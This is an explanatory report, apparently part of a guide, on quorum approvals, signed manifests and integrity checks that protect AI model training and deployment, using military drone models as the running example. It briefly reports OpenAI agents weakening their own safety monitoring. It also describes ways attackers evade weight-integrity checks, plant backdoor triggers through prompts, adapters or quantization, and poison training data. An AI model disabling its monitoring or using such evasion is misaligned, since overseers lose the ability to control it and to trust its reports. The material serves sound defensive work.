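A drone can't act on a withdrawal it hasn't received. An enemy who wants to exploit the flaw in release 12 can jam the radio link to keep the drone on that release, without forging anything. Uptane, a standard for vehicle updates that uses TUF's roles, includes blocked updates in its threat model.

TUF addresses this by making the timestamp expire. If a drone's latest timestamp is too old, it can at least detect that it may have missed something. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular timestamp "heartbeats" by far the most controversial part of the system, because they guard against a fairly narrow threat.

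For a weapon, the hard part is choosing how long a timestamp should last. If timestamps last seven days and drones stop working without a valid one, an enemy can ground the fleet by jamming it for a little over a week. If they last 90 days, drones may fly with a withdrawn model for three months. TUF lets each organization decide what a device does after expiry, so the air force could, for example, have drones switch to a more cautious model instead of grounding them. Drones also need a reliable clock, because an attacker who set the time back could make them accept an expired approval.

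Withdrawal is easier on servers, which are usually online and can request permission repeatedly. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE introduced an open standard for this purpose, the Weight Custody Manifest. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that the standard lets a model's provider give a customer's server access to confidential weights only if the server proves that it runs approved software. It also covers keeping that authorization current. In principle, the provider could withdraw a model by not renewing permission, if the server then erased the weights from memory. The standard is still at an early stage. Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

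### Weights that change after the check

The loader should check the weights as it reads them, the way the training machines check dataset shards. It should then use the checked copy in memory, because an attacker could swap the file on disk before a second read.

An attacker who takes over the machine later can alter the weights directly in memory. Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically checking that the weights a server is using still match the approved digests, ideally through a channel that the hardware enforces. Checking the 10-gigabyte winter model takes one processor core about ten seconds, so a check every ten minutes would use less than 2% of that core's time. A 2-terabyte model would take one core 33 minutes, or 64 cores about half a minute.

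The digests in the manifest may not work for these checks, because software often rearranges weights or converts them to another number format as it loads them. In that case, the approved loader can compute a second set of digests right after loading, or the approvers can sign the converted version.

If the checks follow a fixed schedule, an attacker can put the original weights back just before each one. If the machine instead checks once at a random moment in every ten-minute period, an attacker who swaps the weights for two minutes within one period has about a 20% chance of being caught. Repeated swaps become risky, but a single short one will probably go undetected, and two minutes may be enough for an attack.

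An attacker with full control of the machine can also replace the checking program with one that always reports the right digest, so Banerjee and Aarne prefer a hardware channel. A standard for reporting such evidence may be coming. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the research institute TII developed TRACE, a standard for verifiable evidence about running AI agents, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation, according to *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation* (Kovacs, 2026).

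A model's behavior depends on more than its weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker could add the phrase that triggers a hidden backdoor to a language model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. On a drone, an attacker might change how confident the model must be before it reports a tank. The files containing these instructions and settings therefore belong in the signed manifest and the periodic checks.

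### Urgent updates in the field

Suppose the enemy starts painting its trucks with a pattern that makes the drones misclassify them as ambulances. The unit wants a fix by morning, but the second approver is asleep or out of contact.

For a complete new model, the second signature is rarely the main delay. The winter retraining took about three days. Sending 10 gigabytes to one drone over a 2-megabit-per-second radio link takes another 11 hours, so waiting an hour for Emil to sign adds little.

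The conflict is sharper for small changes, such as a new confidence setting that might take up a few kilobytes and reach every drone within seconds. Using TUF's delegation feature, the approvers could authorize three officers at a forward base to sign settings files for that base's drones, but not weights. Any two of the three would have to sign each change, and both would be nearby. The approvers could cancel this authority later by signing a new list.

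The fastest option is to approve alternatives in advance. Release 12 could contain the winter model, a summer model and a cautious model that marks possible vehicles but leaves a human operator to identify them. Two officers approve all three together, and the counter applies to the whole set. One commander can then switch among them immediately. A malicious commander could choose the wrong model for the conditions, but couldn't load one the quorum hadn't approved. Loading any other model would need two more signatures or an emergency override.

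The same arrangement lets one officer react quickly to a suspected flaw. Releasing a model would take two people, but a single officer could order the drones to use the cautious model. This could make the fleet less useful for a few hours, which is usually better than leaving a dangerous model in use until a second officer answers.

Fallback models need as much testing as the main one. They also become outdated, and last year's cautious model may not have been trained on this year's vehicles. If drones switch to the fallback whenever they lose contact, the enemy can trigger the switch by jamming them. The air force should therefore choose a fallback that it would find acceptable even when the enemy forces the switch.

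### Publishing weights

These protections depend on the air force controlling the drones. When an organization publishes weights, people copy them to their own machines, which don't have the organization's loader, counter or expiry dates. Those people can check the signature to see who published the model, but they don't have to.

Many publishers also want people to change their models. In May 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 of OpenMDW, a permissive license for AI models, and announced that NVIDIA would use it for future releases in several model families. Anyone who fine-tunes such a model creates files with new digests, which the original signature doesn't cover. They can sign the result themselves or leave it unsigned.

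If the publisher discovers a backdoor a month after release, it can delete the download page and warn users. Careful users will stop running the model, but others may never hear about the problem, and those who want the backdoor will keep their copies.

The quorum therefore has to decide using the evidence it has at the time. It can gather more by taking reversible steps first, such as letting outside testers use the model on the organization's own servers for several weeks. Publication should also need its own approval. Every release statement should name the model's destination, so that nobody can use an approval for deployment on drones to publish the model online.

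An organization can enforce quorum approval for model releases by giving the password for its publishing account only to a service that checks the approvals. This prevents one employee from publishing through the official channel alone, but an employee with a readable copy of the weights can still leak them. The weights run without signatures, so only controls on decrypting and copying them can prevent a leak.

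## Choosing the quorum, and who can change or override it

The air force now uses several quorums: two of four approvers for training jobs, two of three officers to unlock weights, and three of five senior officers for the keys its drones rely on. Requiring more signatures makes it harder for attackers to control enough approvers to push through a bad change, but it also makes it more likely that a good one will have to wait because too few approvers are reachable.

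### The arithmetic

Suppose attackers control each of n approvers with probability p, independently of the others, whether through a stolen key, a bribe or blackmail. The chance that they control at least k is

P = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n.

Each term is the chance that they control exactly i people. For a 2-of-3 quorum with p = 5%, there are three ways to control exactly two people and one way to control all three:

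3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725, or about 0.73%.

The same formula gives the chance that enough approvers are available if p is the chance that each one is reachable. The table uses 90% for p.

| Rule | Attackers control enough approvers | Enough approvers are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 90% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 81% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 97.2% |
| 2-of-4 | 1.4% | 99.6% |
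| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.38% | 99.98% |

A 2-of-2 rule is hard to abuse but fails almost one time in five because somebody is asleep or traveling. Adding a third approver to make it 2-of-3 roughly triples the risk of abuse and cuts those failures from 19% to 2.8%. A 3-of-5 rule is harder to abuse than 2-of-3 and fails less often, but every request needs a third review. The 40 release-candidate jobs a week in the earlier example would take 30 hours to review instead of 20.

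A hostile approver can also do harm by refusing to sign. Under 2-of-2, either person can block every release, and the chance that attackers control at least one of the two is 9.75%. Under 3-of-5, blocking a release takes three people, the same number as forcing one through.

The 5% is only an illustration, though an air force can measure how often its officers answer a request. Comparing the rules is more useful than any single figure, but even the comparison depends on the approvers being independent.

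### What approvers have in common

Approvers in one organization usually depend on many of the same people and systems. Their employer can reset all their accounts, and a manager shared by two of them can tell both to sign. If they all carry the same model of smart card, one flaw in it exposes every key, and if they all use the same approval website, whoever controls the site controls what they see.

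Suppose that, on top of the individual risks, there is a 1% chance of a single event that gives attackers all the approvers at once. The risk for a 3-of-5 quorum becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116 ≈ 0.011, or 1.1%,

almost ten times the figure in the table. Moving to 5-of-9 would cut the independent part of the risk to about 0.003%, but the total would still be just over 1%.

Adding approvers therefore helps much less than making them more varied. A good test for a k-of-n rule is whether any single person, product or program could deliver k signatures. For 3-of-5, no three approvers should share a manager, a device model or a signing program. Five approvers would need at least three device models, which is inconvenient to buy and support, and probably few organizations go that far.

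### The Bybit theft

The largest cryptocurrency theft on record shows how one shared program can defeat a quorum. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its customers' money in a wallet that paid out only with signatures from three of six authorized people, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). If attackers had an independent 5% chance of controlling each person, their chance of controlling at least three would be 0.22%. The thieves didn't need to control any of the six because they attacked through the shared program.

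Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the attack.

1. Hackers working for North Korea broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company behind the wallet software. They used this access to alter a script on Safe's website. The change probably dates from 19 February 2025, two days before the theft, according to Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*.
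2. The altered script checked who was using the site. Other customers noticed nothing.
3. On 21 February, Bybit's signers opened what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. When a signer approved it, the script sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet device and then put the original details back.
4. The thieves collected three valid signatures on the substituted transaction and submitted it themselves.
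5. The wallet's program on the blockchain found three genuine signatures from authorized keys and carried out the transaction.

The substituted transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the thieves had written, without moving any money. They then emptied the wallet of $1.46 billion within 13 Ethereum blocks, or under three minutes. Bybit said two outside forensic firms had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems.

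Rivas and colleagues conclude that the website showed the signers the transfer they expected. Their wallet devices received the real transaction, but much of it was unreadable code. Some devices can display the separate fields of a transaction, while others show the user an unreadable string of characters to approve. Even on a device that displays the fields, the most important warning was an operation type of 1 where a normal transfer has 0. Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of that type on 14 January, so a signer who noticed the 1 might still have accepted it.

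Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends a second check on a separate, secure workstation. A script there calculates the transaction's hash, and the signer compares it byte by byte with the hash shown on the wallet device. This would probably have exposed the substitution. Rivas and colleagues would also have used a simpler wallet that could only make transfers, and a service that tests each transaction against fixed rules. Neither depends on tired people comparing long strings, which seems an advantage.

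### Seeing what is being signed

The air force's approvers face the same problem whenever they sign a digest. Suppose Ben and Dana both review run manifests on one internal website. An attacker who controls that site can show them the manifest for job 118 while sending their smart cards the digest of another manifest, which names a poisoned dataset. Both officers sign, the gate finds two valid signatures from people with different roles, and the job starts.

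Each approver therefore needs a way to see what they are signing that doesn't depend on the website.

1. Dana copies the manifest to a workstation that the website's administrators don't manage.
2. She reads it there, and a separately installed program computes its digest.
3. Her signing device shows the digest it is about to sign on its own screen. An ordinary smart card has no screen, so she needs a card reader with one.
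4. She compares the two digests in full and signs only if they match.

Ben should do the same with a different program on a different type of machine, because otherwise a shared workstation only replaces the shared website.

Comparing only the beginning and end of a digest is unsafe. The first four and last four characters of a SHA-256 digest have 16^8, or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations. An attacker can vary a meaningless detail in a false manifest until those eight characters match, and a modern graphics processor can try that many versions within seconds. It is better for the device to scan the digest from the workstation's screen and compare all 64 characters itself.

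A run manifest is short and readable, unlike the code that Bybit's signers faced, but most of its lines are digests. Dana can't learn anything about the video from the winter dataset's line, so she also has to look at some clips, and a compromised viewer could show her clean ones. The viewer should check every clip against the dataset root on the manifest. Like the digest program, it should also run on a machine outside the control of whoever assembled the data.

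### Administrators and the rules themselves

Bybit's signers approved what they thought was a payment, but the transaction replaced the system that counted their signatures. Anyone who can replace the system that counts approvals at an enforcement point has more power than all the approvers combined.

Suppose the air force requires three of five approvers, but three administrators can each edit the policy alone. Besides lowering the threshold or adding an approver, any one of them could exempt a cluster from the check or restore an old policy from a backup. If attackers control each administrator with probability 5%, the chance that they control at least one is

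1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%,

more than 100 times the 0.12% risk for the quorum itself. Adding a sixth and seventh approver would do nothing about it.

Changes to the approval rules need a quorum too, and Google requires a second person to review them. The Bybit theft suggests this isn't enough when the same signatures authorize both routine actions and rule changes, because an attacker who fools the approvers once can then gain permanent control. Rule changes should have their own keys and a higher threshold, as the root role does in The Update Framework.

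A waiting period would also help. If every rule change had taken effect 72 hours after its last signature, with a notice sent to every approver, Bybit's signers would have had three days instead of three minutes to discover what they had signed. But the delay is harmful when a stolen key has to be removed, so one officer should be able to suspend a key immediately, provided the number of signatures required stays the same. The system can limit each officer to one suspension at a time so that a malicious officer can't suspend everyone else.

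Exceptions need as much attention as the main rule. At Google, a service with an approved exception may, in rare cases, run under a looser policy or with the check turned off. Services can also opt out of having jobs blocked at launch if they justify it adequately. Such exceptions are probably unavoidable in a company of that size, but an attacker will look for them first. An air force could require the rule-change quorum to sign each exception and make it expire after 30 days.

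SLSA defines administrators of code repositories as people who can perform privileged operations, such as changing security policy or a project's history. It restrains them mostly through the record of continuous enforcement, which shows any lapse in a control. It calls for a second person mainly for "expunging", the removal of content for legal or privacy reasons, which can leave no public record of what was there. For these removals, the platform should require an administrator and at least one other trusted person.

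Involving that second person is only recommended, and an organization may also keep the log of removals private. It is odd to leave this optional, because an expunged commit doesn't count as a break in continuity. An insider who trained a model on a bad reward function would have good reason to claim that the function had to be removed for privacy. For training code, the air force should require the second person and keep a sealed copy of whatever it removes.

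Administrator rights for AI agents also need tight limits. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### The DNSSEC root key

The most thoroughly documented quorum in civilian use protects the internet's domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the answers to prevent forgery, and all the signatures trace back to one root key. IANA, a group within the nonprofit ICANN, keeps that key at two sites in the United States. About four times a year, it holds a public ceremony to sign three months' worth of working keys with the root key. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the 63rd for 12 November 2026.

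The root key is stored in hardware security modules. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the smart cards of three of seven "crypto officers" to be inserted to activate a module, and enough officers must stay present while it is active. Another seven people hold shares of a key that protects the backups, and any five can together restore that key. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share.

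IANA takes unusual care to keep its officers independent. They must come from separate organizations, and none may be affiliated with ICANN or with the two companies that run the root's daily operations. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the seven officers for the eastern site under Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic, the United States, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. They serve without pay.

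All the smart cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the protection comes from dividing access to the cards between officers and staff. The cards stay in deposit boxes inside the secure site, and each officer keeps the key to one box, as IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* explains. Officers can't enter the building alone, and the staff who can enter don't have the box keys.

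Both halves of this arrangement ran into trouble in 2020. *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (Kühne) reports that the lock on a safe failed in February, the day before a ceremony, and technicians spent about 20 hours drilling it open. Then the COVID-19 pandemic stopped most international travel. The officers lived far apart so that no local event or government could reach them all, but a worldwide travel shutdown could keep many of them away at once. If each of the seven officers were independently available 90% of the time, fewer than three would be available at about one ceremony in 5,700. IANA faced that prospect at its 41st ceremony. Davies, the head of IANA, wrote in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020) that he didn't have high confidence of meeting the normal quorum.

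IANA's contingency plan was a ceremony attended only by staff, who would use three officers' credentials. The officers could send these ahead, or staff could drill open the deposit boxes to get them. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list for DNS operators that using the credentials without the officers there would "shatter confidence" in the system. Davies replied that confidence also came from letting anyone watch and from outside audits. Damas, an officer, thought the most likely outcome was a forced entry with a locksmith.

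Four officers each handed over their credentials to a different ICANN employee, so nobody had to drill the boxes. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes an event with seven people on site, a live stream and the officers taking part remotely. ICANN's board approved the change. The staff signed nine months of material instead of three so that they wouldn't need another ceremony that year.

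The hardware still counted valid cards correctly, but one employer's staff now held all of them. For that ceremony, the safeguard against ICANN itself was publicity rather than the quorum. The exception was sensible, and it was made openly and with the officers' cooperation. It also confirmed that the people who run the building and write the policy can bypass the card holders if they are willing to do it in public. Changes to the policy and deviations from it are approved by a committee that oversees the root key's operation, not by the officers.

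An air force can copy much of this. It could give one of its rule-change keys to an officer in another service and another to an inspector outside the chain of command, and keep the signing devices in a room that neither can enter alone. It can't stream the ceremony to the public, so it would need cleared observers from elsewhere in government. The current root key policy also has a useful rule for emergencies. Extending the usual limits on advance signatures requires the consent of two separate operators and the approval of both their executive managements, so the override still involves more than one organization.

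### Emergency overrides

Most organizations want something faster than that. Google's cluster check normally refuses programs that nobody has reviewed, but it has an emergency flag that lets a developer start one anyway. Google says it allows this because restoring a failed service may require unreviewed code, and because the check itself may break and block legitimate jobs.

Google describes the override as a last resort. A developer who uses it has to write a justification. The system records the details of the job and a reference to a snapshot of the exact code, then notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. The regular checks on running jobs continue to flag the job.

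The procedure gives up preventing a harmful job in return for a high chance of detecting it quickly. Google doesn't mention a second approver before the job starts, so the company relies at that point on the judgment of one person, or of whoever has stolen that person's account. That tradeoff is reasonable for a web service, whose owners can usually replace bad code within minutes of an alert, although they can't recover data that has already leaked.

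The trade-off can be better for training. If Ana has to start a retraining job at 2 a.m., she could start it under an override while its output stays out of the release folder. The approvers then have the three days of training to read and sign the manifest, so no second override is needed at the end. If they refuse, the air force has lost only some computing time.

Emergency releases are harder to make safe, because a drone may act on a bad model before anyone reads the alert. The air force could limit an emergency release to one base's drones, have it expire after 24 hours and require a second signature from any officer on the base. Models that a quorum has approved in advance should cover most urgent cases. The snapshot has to include the weights and settings as well as the code, and the alert has to go to people who aren't under the command of the officer using the override.

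In wartime, there could be more overrides than the security team can review. Suppose 20 bases each use the override twice a day, and a proper review of each snapshot takes two hours. Reviewing them all would take 80 hours a day, or ten people working full time. If the team has only two reviewers, they can examine eight of the 40 cases, and a malicious override has an 80% chance of going unread. Officers would also learn that the override is quicker than the quorum and that nobody complains when they use it. The override would then probably become the normal route, and the two-person rule would be followed mainly in peacetime exercises.

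A cap on overrides could slow this, but a unit under fire will resent the cap and look for a way round it. Removing the reasons for overrides is more promising. If each approver is reachable 90% of the time, a 2-of-2 rule leaves about 19 of every 100 urgent requests without a quorum. A 2-of-3 rule leaves about three, and 3-of-5 about one. Commanders should treat a rising number of overrides as a sign that too few approvers are on duty, and add more before overriding becomes a habit.

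### Exceptions ordered from above

A general may not need the emergency flag, because he can order Ben and Dana to sign. An ordered signature is mathematically identical to one given freely, so no enforcement point can reject it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders, who have the power to override security controls, may also influence internal reviews of their actions. They cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as evidence of what concentrated power can do without accountability.

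There is a serious argument for letting the general override the quorum. Commanders are responsible for the outcome of a battle, and military law gives them authority that a data officer doesn't have. If two engineers can veto a release that a commander believes will save lives, they have taken over a decision that belongs to the commander. The argument against an override is that it would let one person quietly change how 400 weapons behave, which is what the rule was meant to prevent.

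A workable compromise is to let leaders order exceptions, but not secretly or alone. If a general ordered one, the order would itself be a signed statement with a digest, a reason and an expiry date. It could count as one approval, which would make the process faster, but a second would still have to come from somebody outside his chain of command who can refuse without risking their career. The system would send a copy of the order to an inspector before the release went out.

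A leader could still replace the approvers with more obliging ones. Limiting how many can be replaced at once would slow this down and make it easier to notice. IANA replaces at most one long-serving crypto officer per ceremony, mainly to avoid disruption and preserve experience. If the air force changed no more than one of its five senior key holders each quarter, a leader who wanted three loyal ones would have to spread the appointments over three quarters. Replacing key holders who fall ill or die in battle would need an exception, ideally approved by an outside body.

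None of this can stop a leader who controls the buildings, the budget and enough willing technicians. Given time, that leader can have a new loader installed on every drone and start again with new keys, much as IANA's technicians could drill into their own safe. But that takes many people many hours, and any of them can report it.

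## Which parts of the pipeline these controls reach

Even if the air force builds every gate described so far and nobody overrides them, one person acting alone can still change some parts of its AI systems. A gate covers a part best when what people approve is already finished and stable, and when every way to change that part passes through one enforcement point.

The winter dataset meets both conditions. It is complete before job 118 starts, and the training program rejects any file whose digest doesn't match. The new weights don't exist yet when the approvers sign the run manifest, so they can approve only the process that will produce the weights. A copy of the weights on an engineer's own computer is a finished object, but it runs without passing any gate.

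The table assumes that all the earlier gates are in place.

| Stage | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and settings | Fixed exactly | Approvers sign the digests before the job starts |
| Raw data, labels and filtered dataset | Fixed exactly | A signed root covers every file |
| Data filters | Fixed exactly | Their code, settings and weights are ordinary files |
| Starting checkpoint or downloaded base model | Fixed exactly | The digest identifies the file, whoever trained it |
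| Data generated during training | Process only | Approvers can sign the simulator, but not flights that haven't happened |
| Training run | Process only | The weights change at every step |
| Evaluation results | Process only | Approvers can fix the tests in advance, but not the scores |
| Weights at release, after any conversion | Fixed exactly | The files are finished, and the drone checks them |
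| Prompts, thresholds, tool lists and adapters | Fixed exactly | They are small files, but the loader must refuse unsigned ones |
| Live inputs and retrieved documents | Not covered | They keep changing after release, and outsiders can influence them |
| Interactive research jobs | Not covered | They run without a quorum, though they can't write to the release folder |
| Training on a contractor's own cluster | Not covered | The air force doesn't control the scheduler |
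| Models used through another company's online service | Not covered | The air force never holds a file it could sign |
| Copies of decrypted weights | Not covered | They run on machines without a gate |

"Fixed exactly" means only that nobody can swap the object unnoticed, so even a poisoned dataset can be rated that way. The rating for prompts and other small files is the most optimistic, because these files are easy to sign but organizations often change them through a quicker process than a model release.

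### Prompts, thresholds and tool permissions

One new sentence in a language model's system prompt can change its answers within seconds, without any training. Some of the best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said code reviewers had missed the change, eWeek reported. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

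At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, an employee changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on the social network X. The bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service, Newsday (2025) reported. xAI called the change unauthorized and said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, it promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. The company didn't name the employee or explain how the change got past review.

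xAI therefore had a review process, but at least one route bypassed it. The promised checks would close that gap if they covered every route. Publishing prompts and monitoring answers only help people notice a bad change after it has taken effect, as users did in February.

xAI's publication of Grok's system prompts proved unreliable within two months. On 7 July, an update to other code brought outdated instructions back into Grok, where they stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that when xAI explained the resulting antisemitic posts, it quoted an instruction missing from its published prompt history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested publishing each new prompt automatically on deployment. Future of Life Institute's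 *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no disclosure of system prompts for the most advanced models of xAI's competitors OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese companies.

A stricter gate would check the prompt just before the model receives it, since other code may add sentences after the prompt file is reviewed. Some of the text, such as the date, changes between conversations, so approvers would sign the template and the code that fills it in.

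Review can also fail when everyone follows the rules. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding tool worse in March and April 2026 without altering the weights. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second was meant to speed up old sessions, but it had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and it passed several human and automated code reviews. The third added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Anthropic had tested that line for weeks without seeing a problem. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the line four days after release.

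The line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so approvers need test results for the exact set of weights, prompt and settings that people will use. Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to the tool's system prompt, and to gradually introduce any change that might make the model less capable.

On a drone, changing the decision threshold is the equivalent of a one-line prompt change. Suppose the winter model gives each vehicle a score from 0 to 1, and the drone reports a tank at 0.90 or above. In tests on 10,000 civilian trucks, 20 score at least 0.90 and 400 score at least 0.60. If the fleet encounters 20,000 such trucks a day, it will wrongly report about 40 of them as tanks. An engineer who lowers the threshold to 0.60 raises that to about 800 without changing the model's weights.

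Tool permissions determine what a model's output can do. A language model that helps staff plan flights might have access to maps and weather reports. If a technician also connects it to the system that files flight orders, a mistaken answer can send an aircraft to the wrong place. The list of permitted tools should be part of the signed release, but the order system has to check that list itself, because otherwise the technician can bypass it by giving the model a password.

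A tool can also change while its name stays the same. If someone removes a hospital from the map service, the model may plan a route over it even though all of the model's own files still match their digests. The filters around a model need the same protection. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an attacker who controls these filters could bypass safeguards for chosen users while everything looks normal to security staff.

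### Adapters and quantization

An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that specializes a base model. In the LoRA method, software leaves each large table of weights, W, unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A. For an input x, the layer then computes

Wx + BAx.

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, B and A together contain 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. An adapter file can therefore be small enough to send over a slow radio link and swap between missions.

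Checks that cover only the base weights won't detect a malicious adapter, because an adapter leaves those weights unchanged. The loader has to refuse any adapter that the signed manifest doesn't list. Approvers also have to sign each adapter together with its base model, because the same adapter can behave differently on another base.

Quantization, which makes the weights less precise, can make the model that the drone runs behave differently from the one that testers examine. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, study backdoors that become active only after quantization. An honest engineer can activate such a backdoor by converting the model, and tests on the full-precision file won't reveal it.

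Yang and colleagues propose a repair that needs no retraining. If Q(W) stands for the quantized weights, quantization has shifted the model by Q(W) − W. They move the original weights a little in the opposite direction,

W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W),

and then quantize W′. The number α sets the size of the correction, and they choose it so that the model stays accurate. In their tests on image classifiers, this brought the backdoors' success rate close to zero. It doesn't help if the quantization software itself is malicious, so that software needs two-person review as well. *ReQOR* (2026) takes a different approach and uses the full-precision model's normal behavior as a reference for repairing the quantized version.

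*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an adapter can pass an audit on the full-precision base model and still make harmful decisions once the deployer quantizes that base. This requires no tampering with the base model. Li and colleagues recommend testing the adapter on both versions of the base, checking its answers against the correct ones, and repeating the test whenever the quantization settings change.

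The air force should therefore convert the model first, then test it, and then sign it. If testers approve the winter model on Monday and an engineer quantizes it on Tuesday, the officers who sign on Wednesday will approve an untested file.

### Base models from other organizations

Few organizations train every model from scratch. If an air force downloads a base model, its approvers can sign the file's digest, and from then on nobody can swap the file. But they know little about how another company produced the model.

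Banerjee and Aarne give an example from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Banerjee and Aarne say this let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. Someone who downloads R1 and checks its digest still gets whatever the model learned from that text, because the digest only confirms that the file is the one DeepSeek published.

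The Coalition for Secure AI wants developers to document the origin of every pre-trained model they use, including any earlier models it derives from. A buyer can require these records in the contract. For a free download, the records may not exist, and the user has to rely on tests that a good backdoor is designed to pass. The air force might avoid the problem by training a small vehicle-recognition model from scratch on its own data, but a large language model would usually cost too much to train that way.

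Choosing a base model should require slower approval than an ordinary retraining job, since every later version built on that model inherits its flaws. A month of outside testing would be a heavy burden on a weekly update, but it would be more practical for a base model, which the air force might change only once a year.

A customer who uses a model on another company's servers has no model file to sign. When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, the tool changed for customers who had changed nothing themselves. A contract can usefully require the provider to keep a fixed version available and announce changes in advance, but the customer can't enforce this technically unless the provider's servers can produce proof of which weights and settings they are using.

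### Contractors' clusters

These controls also don't reach training that a contractor does on its own machines. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, different teams usually handle different stages of a large model's development and store the model on separate systems between stages. Careless permissions on one of those systems could let an insider alter the weights. If the air force signs the file on arrival, the signature protects it against later changes, but someone at the contractor may already have changed the weights.

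The simplest remedy is to have the contractor's staff work on the air force's cluster, where their jobs need the same approval as everyone else's. The contractor loses some freedom to use its own tools, and the air force has to provide enough computing power.

Alternatively, the contractor can develop the model in-house and hand over the code, data and settings instead of the weights. The air force reviews these and does the final training run itself. For the winter retraining, this would take about three days. This is much easier than auditing the contractor's run because the air force releases its own weights and discards the contractor's, so the two sets don't have to match bit for bit.

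Some contractors will refuse because they consider their training methods a trade secret. They could install a gate on their own cluster, but their administrators would control it. Hardware attestation and replays of sampled training steps provide some evidence, with the limits described earlier. Without such evidence, the air force should treat the delivered weights like a model downloaded from the internet, even if it has worked with the contractor for years.

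### Evaluation results

Approvers usually decide on a release from a summary of test results, and the person who prepares that summary can influence the decision without changing the model. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* warns that insecure evaluation can expose a model to tampering and biased performance figures. It recommends checking the model's code and the test data for tampering during testing.

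Selecting results is harder to detect than altering them, because every number in the report can be genuine. Suppose the winter model identifies 90% of vehicles correctly and needs 92% to pass. On a random sample of 500 clips, it has about a 7.5% chance of getting at least 460 right and passing by luck. If an engineer tries 20 separate samples and reports only the best, the chance rises to

1 − (1 − 0.075)^20 ≈ 79%.

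The engineer can also choose a measure that hides the model's failures. In a test with 10,000 clips, 100 of which show ambulances, a model that gets all 100 wrong loses only one percentage point of overall accuracy. The approvers would see the problem only if they had a separate score for ambulances.

To prevent this, the approvers can sign a test plan before training ends. The plan would contain the digests of the test data and scoring program, the number of runs, the random seeds, the pass marks, and separate scores for vehicles the drone must not confuse. A testing service that the engineers don't administer would run the plan on the finished weights. It would sign every score together with the digest of the tested file and send them directly to the approvers.

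The engineer can retrain a failed model and try again, so the service should also report how many earlier candidates failed the same test. Engineers shouldn't see the final test clips, because someone could add them to the training data, so they need a second collection of clips for everyday experiments. Signing the plan might take an hour per release. Creating the second collection might take several weeks, but the air force can reuse it until the enemy's vehicles change.

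A test plan written in good faith can still omit the test that matters, as Anthropic's experience with the length limit shows. Approvers should be able to request extra tests after seeing the results, as long as the original tests stay in the record.

### A retraining cycle for mine-hunting drones

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) is a documented example of rapid retraining of deployed models. It updates the models that help unmanned underwater vehicles recognize mines in sonar and camera images. According to ExecutiveBiz, the program began in 2022 with five companies: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI, and Weights & Biases.

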